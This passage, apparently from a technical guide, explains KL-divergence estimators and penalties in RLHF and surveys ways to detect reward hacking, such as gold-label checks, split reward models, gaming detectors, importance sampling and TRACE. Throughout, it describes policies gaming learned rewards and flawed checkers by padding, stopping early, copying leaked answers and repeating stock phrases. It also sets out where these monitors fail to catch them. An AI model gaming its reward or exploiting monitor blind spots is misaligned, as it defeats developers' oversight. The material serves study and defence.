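The first estimator, k₁, is the plain log-ratio. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but single values are often negative, although the divergence never is. The squared form, k₂, is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. GRPO uses k₃, which adds q − 1 to the log-ratio, where q is the reference model's probability for a sample divided by the policy's. k₃ is also never negative, and its average is correct because q averages 1 over the policy's own samples.

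In the egg example, where training raised the long answer's share from 50% to 90%, the true divergence is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | Value for the long answer | Value for the short answer | Average over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k₂ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k₃ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k₁ and 1.42 times for k₂ and k₃, and k₂ had a bias of 0.2%. At 0.5 nats, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k₁, 1.73 times for k₂ and 1.7 times for k₃, and the bias of k₂ rose to 25%. k₃ therefore has a large advantage over k₁ when the policy has barely moved, but the advantage shrinks as the policy drifts.

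k₃ can also give a misleadingly low reading when the policy has almost stopped doing something. Suppose the reference policy adds a caveat half the time and the trained policy does so once in 1,000 responses. The true divergence is 0.69 nats. k₃ is 0.19 for every response without the caveat and about 493 for the rare response with it. A batch of 512 responses has a 60% chance of containing no caveat, in which case the dashboard shows 0.19. k₁ would show 0.69.

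The samples must also come from the policy whose drift the developer wants to measure. According to the PyTorch documentation, k₃ is still non-negative on tokens from any other source, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. This mismatch can occur when a run scores responses that an earlier version of the policy generated.

A developer who needs a less noisy estimate can compute the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position, not just the sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) develops an unbiased estimator that does this. For a dashboard, k₁ is usually enough. If each of 500 tokens contributes 0.01 nats on average and the contributions behave like independent normal variables, a single response's total has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats, but the average over 512 responses has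 a standard error of about 0.14 nats.

### Nats per token and nats per response

Some training logs report the KL divergence per token and others report it per response. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token looks negligible, but over a 500-token response it adds up to 5 nats, about the KL divergence of best-of-400 sampling. If responses grow to 1,000 tokens while the per-token average stays the same, the total is 10 nats, about the same as best-of-60,000. Since longer responses are one of the most common results of reward hacking, a developer should log the total per response and the response length alongside any per-token average.

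### What goes wrong in the loss

A developer who wants to penalise drift can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as early RLHF did with PPO, or add it to the training loss, as GRPO does. These look equivalent but produce different updates. The gradient of the divergence has two parts:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat{k}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{k}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

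The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts. The first is the change in the estimate for a fixed set of samples, and the second comes from the change in which samples the policy produces. Automatic differentiation computes only the first part when the estimate is in the loss, and the update contains only the second when the estimate is in the reward.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the first part of the gradient for each estimator. For k₁, it averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. For k₂, it is the correct gradient, even though k₂ is a biased estimator. For k₃, it is the gradient of the reversed divergence, from the reference policy to the trained one. The paper also points out that a loss computed separately for each token ignores that token's effect on later ones.

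In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four of these arrangements. A program checked the answers instead of a learned reward model, so the results only describe how the penalty behaves.

| Estimator and position | Expected gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
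| k₁ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k₂ in the loss | Correct for a single token | Not tested |
| k₃ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k₃ in the loss | Reversed divergence | Stable |

Putting k₁ in the reward gave better models than putting k₃ in the loss, the other stable arrangement. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on science questions for Llama.

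*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports worse results for k₃ in the loss, with severe instability and sudden jumps in the gradient. It covers diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, and treats each response as a single unit. The value of q for a whole response can be enormous, which probably explains the difference from Shah and colleagues' results. With k₁ in the loss, the estimated divergence fell below zero and the policy drifted unchecked. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that reports the value of k₃ but trains with the gradient of k₂. That gradient is also biased when the samples come from an older policy, though generally less than those of k₁ and k₃.

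The reversed divergence matters for reward hacking because it averages over the reference policy's responses, which rarely contain a new exploit. Tang and Munos give a formula for the policy that is optimal under a reversed penalty. Applied to the stock phrase that appears in one response in 10,000, at β = 0.5, it gives the following:

| How much the reward model overrates the phrase | Share of responses with the phrase, intended penalty | Share with reversed penalty |
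|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 5 points | 69% | 90% |

The calculation treats each response as one choice, which GRPO's token-by-token loss only approximates. The calculation is still a reason to distrust a β value copied from a setup that penalises drift differently.

A short trial may not reveal any of this. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a penalty strong enough to keep KL low, the correct gradient and the k₃ loss led to almost the same trade-off between reward and KL. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. In that experiment the policy started far from the reference, and the two methods differed clearly, with the k₃ loss doing little to reduce the divergence.

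### Penalty, limit and monitor

A KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the proxy reward, which discourages drift but doesn't cap it. At β = 0.1, 10 nats of drift increase the training objective whenever they raise the proxy reward by more than 1 point, and an exploit that adds 5 points can offset up to 50 nats. KL levels off once further drift would add more penalty than reward. The policy may have settled on an exploit by then, so a flat KL curve doesn't rule out reward hacking.

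An adaptive penalty adjusts β to keep KL near a chosen target. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the controller used in the 2019 work that first applied RLHF to language models. It raised β when KL was above the target and lowered it when KL was below, by at most 2% per update. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double if KL stays at twice the target. Runs with different random seeds ended at about the same KL, which made them easier to compare. Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β, and that many reasoning recipes use no KL penalty.

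A hard limit stops the run or rejects a checkpoint once KL reaches a set value, regardless of how much reward further drift would bring. PPO's clipping restrains each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model.

Monitoring KL doesn't affect training, so a developer can drop the KL penalty and still track KL, as long as they keep a copy of the reference model to compute it. Lambert writes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. He also shows a GRPO run with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

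### Why equal KL does not mean equal risk

A policy at 5 nats is as far from its starting distribution as best-of-400 sampling, but the two may have changed in different ways. Best-of-n changes the distribution only by favouring responses with a higher proxy reward. Gradient training also changes things unrelated to the reward, because every update affects parameters that many responses share. Because PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, though it works well for comparing runs of the same method.

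A few tokens can also account for most of the total. A response with 0.01 nats at each of 500 tokens has a total of 5 nats, and so does one with 0.45 nats at each of ten tokens and about 0.001 at each of the other 490. The first might be a slight change in tone throughout, while the second involves ten specific decisions.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses opens with a heading, and that one in 1,000 stops after its first sentence. A policy that always adds the heading and a policy that always stops after one sentence each have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, the same as best-of-2,700 sampling. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the opening tokens in the first case and from the token that ends the response in the second. The heading is harmless, but stopping early is the exploit that earned full marks from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

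A developer can learn more by sorting the tokens in a sample of responses by log-ratio and reading the passages around the largest values. This takes no extra computation, because the monitor already computes the log-ratios, and it shows whether the drift is in the formatting, the reasoning or the point at which responses end.

### How well KL guards against reward hacking

The best argument for KL as a guard is that it needs no labels and measures drift from the reference policy, which is a real cause of reward model failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes practical RLHF as moving the policy enough to improve it but not so far that training optimises the reward outside the domain where it is reliable. This argument assumes that the reward model was trained on responses like the reference policy's. If the preference data came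 from other models, the reference policy's responses may already differ from the reward model's training data, and staying close to them gives less protection.

Some evidence also suggests that gold reward peaks at a predictable KL, as it did for both policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With win rate judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A developer who has located the peak for one setup therefore has some reason to expect it at a similar KL in a similar setup.

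In the same experiments, policies with smaller KL budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so a tight limit may stop a policy from learning better answers before it stops the policy from padding them. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but didn't eliminate the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

The main objection is that an exploit can lie close to the reference policy. If the reference policy already uses an exploit in 10% of its responses, a policy that always uses it can have a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats. If only one prompt in 20 allows the exploit, the average over all prompts is about 0.12 nats. In the experiment by Moya, Thornley and Lin, GRPO raised the share of responses with copied hints from 39% to 97%. If the shares were the same for every prompt, this increase could produce a divergence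 as low as 0.8 nats, about the same as best-of-5 sampling. The policy had learned that exploit before GRPO began, so the exploit was unusually close to the reference policy. A habit that annotators' preferences already encourage, such as padding, may be nearly as close.

The mathematical guarantees don't help much at the KL distances that matter. The inequality that Aminian and colleagues use bounds the change in true reward, but at 2 nats the bound equals the reward's whole range, so at 5 nats it rules out nothing. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays near zero.

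High KL without any harm is also common. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL. A developer who stops every run at a fixed KL will therefore discard some policies that have only learned a new format.

### Does the penalty improve the gold reward?

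Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty strengths, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on that curve but didn't measurably raise the gold reward at any given KL, so its effect on gold reward was equivalent to early stopping.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. A developer who compares settings by plotting only proxy reward against KL would therefore see an improvement even though the gold reward was the same. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

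"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its result on explicit KL penalties could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also implicitly limits each update, which slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. The paper doesn't explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The experiment covers one family of models with a synthetic gold reward, so it doesn't show that penalties never help.

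Early stopping is still useful even if nobody knows exactly when to stop. It may explain why conservative ensembles of reward models prevented over-optimisation under PPO only when combined with a small KL penalty, since the penalty could have stopped the policy from drifting further before the gold reward began to fall. A developer who labels checkpoints regularly can get the same benefit by choosing the best one.

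### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) cites DAPO, an open recipe from 2025, as an example. The DAPO paper argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The Dr. GRPO paper gives a reason more relevant to reward hacking. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but a rule that checks the final answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy drifts. Removing the term also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

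In Lambert's more recent examples, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0. Their main problem was a mismatch between the policy being updated and the version that had generated the responses. Instability increased in tasks with more than ten turns and was absent in those with fewer than five. Newer methods therefore restrict drift from the version that generated the responses, which keeps training stable but doesn't limit the distance from the reference policy.

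Other developers keep the penalty. Lambert notes that open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. Shah and colleagues found that even β = 0.005 stabilised asynchronous runs, in which the policy learns from responses written by older versions of itself. They add that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

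A reset replaces the frozen reference with the current policy, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Nvidia for long reasoning runs, combines a KL penalty with such resets. With a learned reward, resets remove much of the penalty's protection, because the reference moves away from the reward model's fixed training data. If the square root of KL adds up across stages, as Gao and colleagues assume in their analysis of repeated RLHF, four stages of 5 nats each put the policy about 80 nats from where it started, while the KL from the latest reference never exceeds 5. A developer who resets the reference should keep logging the KL from the original one.

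These recipes mostly depend on verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. They are therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe without a penalty, and the reason given for Dr. GRPO implies that it is not. Gao and colleagues used learned rewards, so their results are more relevant. Those results suggest that a developer can drop the penalty if something else stops the run in time.

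### Setting a limit and revising it

The KL divergence at which the gold curve peaks in a best-of-n trial is a sensible point for the first gold-label check during PPO. In this check, judges compare responses from the current policy and the reference policy to the same prompts without knowing which policy wrote which. If the curve peaks at n = 16, for example, the first check would come at 1.8 nats, or 0.0037 nats per token for 500-token responses. Stopping PPO at that distance would probably forgo most of the possible improvement.

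Later checks can be spaced evenly in the square root of KL, at about 7.3 and 16.5 nats in this example. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so these checks would be about equally far apart in training time. The developer should also collect labels when the proxy reward has risen by the amount at which the best-of-n gold curve began to fall, whatever the KL is.

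If the best-of-n curve was still rising at the largest n, the limit is only the largest KL divergence tested, which is 4.5 nats for a trial with 256 samples per prompt.

The check has to use gold labels because the KL calculation includes neither the reward model nor the quality of the responses. A sound reward model and a flawed one can move a policy by the same distance. With 200 right-or-wrong labels for each policy, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, so the check detects a large fall but could miss a small one. If the gold reward is still rising, the developer can raise the KL limit and continue. If the gold reward has fallen while the proxy reward rose, the run should stop even if KL is far below the limit.

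A KL limit applies only to the setup that produced it. Retraining the reward model changes where the gold reward peaks, so the developer should repeat the best-of-n trial. Replacing the reference policy changes the point from which KL is measured. A different mix of prompts can make an exploit more common without changing the average KL much. Switching from PPO to GRPO, or moving the penalty from the reward to the loss, changes how KL grows during training, so the first run afterwards needs earlier and more frequent checks. A larger policy is a weaker reason to recalibrate, though the evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

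## Signs of exploitation in controlled training runs

The strongest sign of reward hacking during a run is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent gold measure stalls or falls. A fall larger than the sampling error is easy to interpret, but a stall could also mean that the policy has reached the limit of its ability or that the developer collected too few labels to detect a small gain.

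With a Bradley-Terry reward model, a developer can test a stall by comparing the preferences that the scores predict with judges' actual preferences. Suppose every response from the current policy scores 1.0 higher than the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model predicts that judges will prefer the new response 73% of the time. If they prefer it in only 110 of 200 comparisons, or 55%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, and the prediction is clearly too high. When the score differences vary, the developer should calculate the predicted probability for each pair and average the probabilities.

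In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler ratio, the gain in accuracy per unit of proxy reward. When they trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded only the format of its answers, the reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold. The ratio was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer. These rewards were mostly hand-written rules, so the result applies to learned rewards by analogy. The ratio also depends on the scale of the reward, so it can only compare runs whose rewards share a scale.

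A gap between proxy and gold rewards can arise without exploitation when the two are measured on different conversations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy from different points in training. The reward model significantly overestimated the improvement, but much of the error arose because it had scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. The gap shrank considerably when the reward model scored the crowdworkers' own conversations. A developer should therefore measure both rewards on the same responses to the same prompts.

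### Training on one reward model and checking with another

Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new labels. They divided their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one as the reward for PPO and the other only to score the resulting responses. This resembles a split into training and test data, but it tests how far the policy has overfitted to one reward model.

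Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on a common set of several thousand held-out samples, to remove its arbitrary zero point. The adjusted scores from the training reward model and a second reward model agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model scored the policy higher. Larger reward models were more robust to training. A 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave low scores to small policies trained against equally small reward models.

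The second reward model can reveal errors caused by the particular comparisons in one half of the data. Like an ensemble, it misses errors that the models share. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Both reward models could learn to favour invented links, and their scores would then rise together as the policy invented more. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make the experiment inconclusive.

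The split is still useful as a one-sided test. A widening gap is good evidence that the policy is exploiting something peculiar to the training reward model, though the policy may still be improving then. The 150,000-sample mark is specific to these runs, which limited responses to 32 tokens and so left little room for padding. A reward model later trained on all the data should make fewer errors of the kind the split detects, but halving a small dataset may leave both reward models too weak to be informative.

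### Failures inherited from the starting model

A trained policy that gives bad answers may have learned them in training, or the starting model may have given them already. Yao and colleagues propose two measures to separate these cases. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of the trained policy's responses that a gold judge classifies as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share, calculated only over prompts where the trained policy's response earns a higher proxy reward than the starting model's:

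$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{start}})\big)$$

If NRFR is higher than RHR, hacking is more common where the proxy reward rose than it is overall.

They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A larger model from the same family was the gold judge. The simplest reward depended only on whether the policy refused and whether the prompt was risky. A better one also measured word overlap between the response and a reference answer, and a third added credit for naming objects in the image. The table gives results on 320 clear-cut test prompts.

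| Reward and measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only, RHR | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Refusal and reference answer, RHR | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Refusal, reference answer and objects, RHR | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Refusal and reference answer, responses worse than the starting model's | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

NRFR exceeded RHR for the first two rewards at both 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively created failures. NRFR alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't measure whether the starting model's response had already failed. Suppose 20 of 50 responses with a higher proxy reward are hacking, for an NRFR of 40%. If the starting model had also refused needlessly on 18 of those 20 prompts, and training only shortened its refusals, just two of the failures are new.

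Their direct comparisons are better evidence. The judge scored the starting model's and the trained model's responses to each prompt from 0 to 10. With the refusal-only reward, the average fell by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion, where 54.9% of responses got worse. Inherited failures cannot explain a fall in the average. With the reference-answer reward, the average rose at every size, but many individual responses scored lower, as the last row of the table shows. Some of those drops may be noise, since two responses sampled from the same model can get different scores. A developer can measure that noise by having the judge compare two sets of responses from the starting model.

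Rewarding the policy for naming objects raised RHR by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four sizes. Each difference is within the sampling error for 320 prompts, but an increase is consistent with the design, because a policy can name objects without using them to answer. In the chart task, the extra check used a language model to judge whether the response fitted the image, and it lowered RHR from 10.0% to 8.5%. The same model was also the gold judge, so some of that improvement could come from errors shared by the reward and the gold measure.

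A developer can separate inherited failures from new ones by also labeling the starting model's responses and counting the prompts that changed from pass to fail. This doubles the labeling for the first check only, since the same starting responses and labels can be reused for the rest of the run.

### A detector for evaluator gaming

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for signs in the responses themselves. They sort gaming into three categories: exploiting format with bullet points and headings, adding length without information, and reaching correct answers through invalid reasoning. Their perturbation test changes a response's format in one version and its content in another, and measures how far each change lowers the judge's score. The share of the total drop that comes from format is

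$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They flag a response when G exceeds 0.6. In one of their examples, a clear summary has a format drop of 0.08 and a content drop of 0.15, so G is 0.35. A repetitive summary full of bullet points has a format drop of 0.31, but changing its content raises the score by 0.12. That gives a G of 1.6, although Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, so a developer who uses the formula needs a rule for negative drops.

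The full detector combines this test with two others. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other detects when answers become more accurate while the reasoning becomes less valid. Akter and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 human-labelled instances from four tasks, with Llama-3 models trained by DPO or RLHF. The judges were GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, both following written instructions, so the experiment tests generative judges, not reward models trained on comparisons.

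The detector's headline results are 74.2% precision (the share of flagged responses that people also considered gaming) and 78.6% recall (the share of gaming responses that the detector flagged). These match the results for the best single combination of task and judge. Another table gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full detector, which are safer estimates of typical performance. People classed 17.1% of responses as gaming. At the lower figures, the detector would flag about 179 of every 1,000 responses, 51 of them wrongly, and miss 42 of the 171 that were gaming.

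The detector's false positive rate is about 6%, in line with the 6.2% that Akter and colleagues report. The rate rose to 18.3% when the rewritten response failed a check that its meaning was unchanged. Even 6% is high at the start of a run, when gaming is rare. If 2% of responses involve gaming and the detector's error rates stay the same, about four in five alarms will be false.

The detector gave some warning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. Across conditions, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before the policy's human win rate fell below 50%. The GPT-4 example used DPO, though, and the correlation tracker needs human scores throughout training. A developer who already has those scores could plot them directly as a gold measure.

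The format test misses most exploits that don't depend on format. It caught 11.7% to 18.3% of responses with confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations, while the correlation tracker caught 67.1% to 71.4%. The rewording test of a policy trained on Skywork-1.5B has the same limitation.

### Hidden states as evidence about the reward

A developer can examine the policy's hidden states (its internal activations at each token) instead of its text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these hidden states for pairs of responses. Two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also received more similar scores from the reward model.

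The R2M method feeds the policy's latest hidden states into the reward model's final layers and retrains those layers throughout the run. With RLOO and a Llama-3 policy, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states apparently carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

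Huang and colleagues measured how well hidden states reflect preferences and scores, but didn't test whether hidden states change before gold reward falls, so their results don't show that hidden states can warn of reward hacking. R2M also creates its own training pairs by treating the highest-scoring response in a group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. If the reward model confidently overrates padding, training on those pairs will make it overrate padding more.

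### Signs that need no labels

A developer can compute several other signs from the responses and scores the run already produces. None of them alone proves reward hacking, because each also appears in healthy runs.

**Length.** Useful reasoning and harder prompts both make responses longer. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary RLOO made a Qwen policy's responses 43% longer on AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.0% and the length-corrected rate from 15.5% to 21.9%, so length explains some of the gain but probably not all of it. Akter and colleagues report a score of 0.534 for a detector that used only length. They call the score F1 (which combines precision and recall) in one place and AUC in another, but it is weak on either measure. A sharp drop in length also deserves attention, because policies trained on some judges collapsed to a single opening sentence.

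**Repeated phrases.** Early in their project, Bai and colleagues trained many policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which they attribute to over-optimising harmlessness. In the harmlessness data, annotators had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a good reply looks like. A developer can find such habits by comparing how often openings and short word sequences appear in the trained policy's responses and in the starting policy's. Repetition is suspicious when a phrase spreads to prompts where it doesn't belong, but harmless when the prompts call for it, as with a required format or a standard refusal of dangerous requests.

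**Loss of variety.** Huang and colleagues note that responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training, and that the reward model then often gives them nearly identical scores. This may mean the policy has settled on an exploit, but it also happens when the policy has learned the only right answer to a question. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, are a better test because many different responses could be good.

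**Entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible responses:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

In the egg example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats when the padded answer's share rises from 50% to 90%, but it would fall by the same amount if the concise answer's share rose to 90%. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF tends to lower entropy anyway, so it is more useful to compare a run with earlier runs of the same kind. A learning rate that is too high may also cause a sudden drop.

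**Reward jumps.** A policy that discovers an exploit can gain reward quickly. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase. In their smallest model, reward rose fastest under RLOO, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The judge classed about 67% of responses as hacking under RLOO and DAPO, compared with roughly half under GRPO. But reward can also jump when the policy learns to finish its answers within the token limit, or when a batch contains easier prompts. Scoring a fixed set of prompts throughout the run rules out easier prompts as the cause.

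A gradual rise in reward doesn't rule out exploitation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* disguised a leaked answer as a calculation with up to three steps. Adding steps slowed the rise, but every run eventually came close to the maximum reward.

Scores beyond the range of the reward model's training data are a sign of exploitation specific to learned rewards. Bai and colleagues compared their policy's scores with those of responses in the preference data. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail, where there was little data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. A high score alone doesn't prove exploitation, because good responses also score highly, but the reward model is less reliable in the upper tail. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons between responses from the earliest models, 70% on those from rejection sampling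 and 67% on those from RLHF policies. Part of that decline may be because two good responses are harder to tell apart.

These signs are most useful for deciding which responses to label. A developer with 200 gold labels might use 100 on random responses and 100 on responses with a suspicious feature. The two sets need to stay separate because only the random set gives a fair estimate of average quality.

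### Warnings before an exploit is common

All the signs so far depend on responses that the policy already writes fairly often. In 2026, EleutherAI, a research organisation, published a method for estimating the probability of an exploit while it is still rare. The method uses importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the exploit is common and then corrects for how unlikely the policy is to write them.

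Suppose a policy starts its reasoning in a certain way once in 100,000 responses, and that an exploit follows 20% of the time. An observer would need about 500,000 ordinary responses to see one exploit. If the developer writes that start for the policy, an exploit appears about once in five attempts. The developer can then multiply 20% by one in 100,000 to get the exploit rate in ordinary responses, two in a million.

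To find such openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out, then had the copy write its own reasoning. They used the first words of that reasoning as openings for the model under study, GPT-OSS-20b. They tested the method on coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers. They trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits with supervised fine-tuning and did not use reinforcement learning.

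The estimates were far too low at first. At the first checkpoint, the true exploit rate was about 3 in 10,000 and the estimate was 3 in a billion. At checkpoint 44, the true rate was 6.6% and the estimate was 1.2%. By checkpoint 76, the true rate was 35%, but the estimate had passed 100%. The early estimates were low partly because the method targeted deliberate exploits. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning before 62.5% of successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so the model seemed to have produced those exploits by accident.

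The trend in the estimates was much more informative than their level. The slope predicted which types of exploit would eventually exceed a 10% rate, with an AUC of 0.90 after about five training steps and 1.00 after about 14, when exploits still made up less than 1% of responses. With openings that another language model wrote on request, the AUC after about 14 steps was only 0.52.

This perfect score is based on 16 cases, six of which exceeded the threshold. Only two of the other ten came from the model trained on exploits, and eight came from models trained on different data. The researchers point out that the method may therefore have done little more than distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that were not.

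TRACE, the detector in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measures how early a solution's reasoning is enough to earn the reward. It cuts the reasoning at several points, forces the policy to answer immediately, and averages the proxy reward over several answers at each cut. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. An honest solution might earn 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 at five evenly spaced cuts, averaging 0.24. A policy that copied a leaked answer might earn 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, averaging 0.96.

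TRACE uses the starting policy's average score as its threshold, so it needs no labelled examples of hacking. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, its F1 approached 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning. On code, TRACE's F1 was about 0.6 and the language model's was below 0.1. Neither the length of the reasoning nor KL divergence separated the hacking run from the honest one. TRACE detects hacking soon after it begins, but the experiments give no evidence that it can predict it.

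TRACE can raise false alarms when a policy can produce the answer early but keeps writing, or when it can guess from a short list of choices. It can also miss hacking if the starting policy already exploits the loophole, because that raises the threshold. It cannot score a response without reasoning, which excluded a small coding model that had learned to skip reasoning.

Both methods were tested on loopholes in tasks, not on preference models. The "reward model loopholes" in the TRACE experiments were faults in rule-based checks, such as accepting any negative number as correct. Applying EleutherAI's method to a learned reward would require examples of responses the reward model overrates, which a perturbation test or adversarial search could supply. TRACE is harder to transfer because many conversational responses have no final answer to force. Also, if a process reward model scores a response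 by its lowest-scoring step, removing later steps can never lower the score, so honest solutions could earn a high reward early and look like exploits.

### Comparing the signs

| Sign | What the developer measures | Labels needed | Evidence of lead time | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and gold rewards diverge | Both rewards on the same responses | Gold labels at each checkpoint | None, since it detects harm already under way | Mismatched prompts, noisy labels, a policy at its limit |
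| Split reward models diverge | Scores from models trained on separate halves of the data | Existing comparisons only | Lead over human judgement not measured | Different zero points, unequal halves |
| High RHR and NRFR | Share of responses judged as hacking, overall and where proxy reward rose | A gold verdict on each response | None | Failures inherited from the starting model, judge bias |
| Combined gaming detector | Effects of format and content, correlation with people, validity of reasoning | Human scores and labelled examples | Median of three checkpoints in Akter and colleagues | Useful formatting, faulty rewrites, low rates of gaming |
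| Length | Average and spread of response length | None | None | Harder prompts, useful reasoning |
| Repeated phrases | Frequency compared with the starting policy | None | None | Required formats, appropriate refusals |
| Loss of variety or entropy | Differences between responses, spread of probability | None | None | Ordinary RLHF, questions with one answer |
| Reward jumps | Proxy reward on a fixed set of prompts | None | None | A newly learned format, fewer unfinished answers |
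| Scores beyond the training range | Policy's scores compared with those in the preference data | None | None | Better responses |
| Importance-sampling trend | Estimated rate of a known exploit | Examples of the exploit | Ranked exploit types while rates were below 1%, in supervised fine-tuning | Too few cases to tell |
| TRACE | Reward earned by truncated reasoning | None, if the starting policy is honest | None before hacking begins | Overlong reasoning, multiple-choice questions |

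## What developers report from their own training

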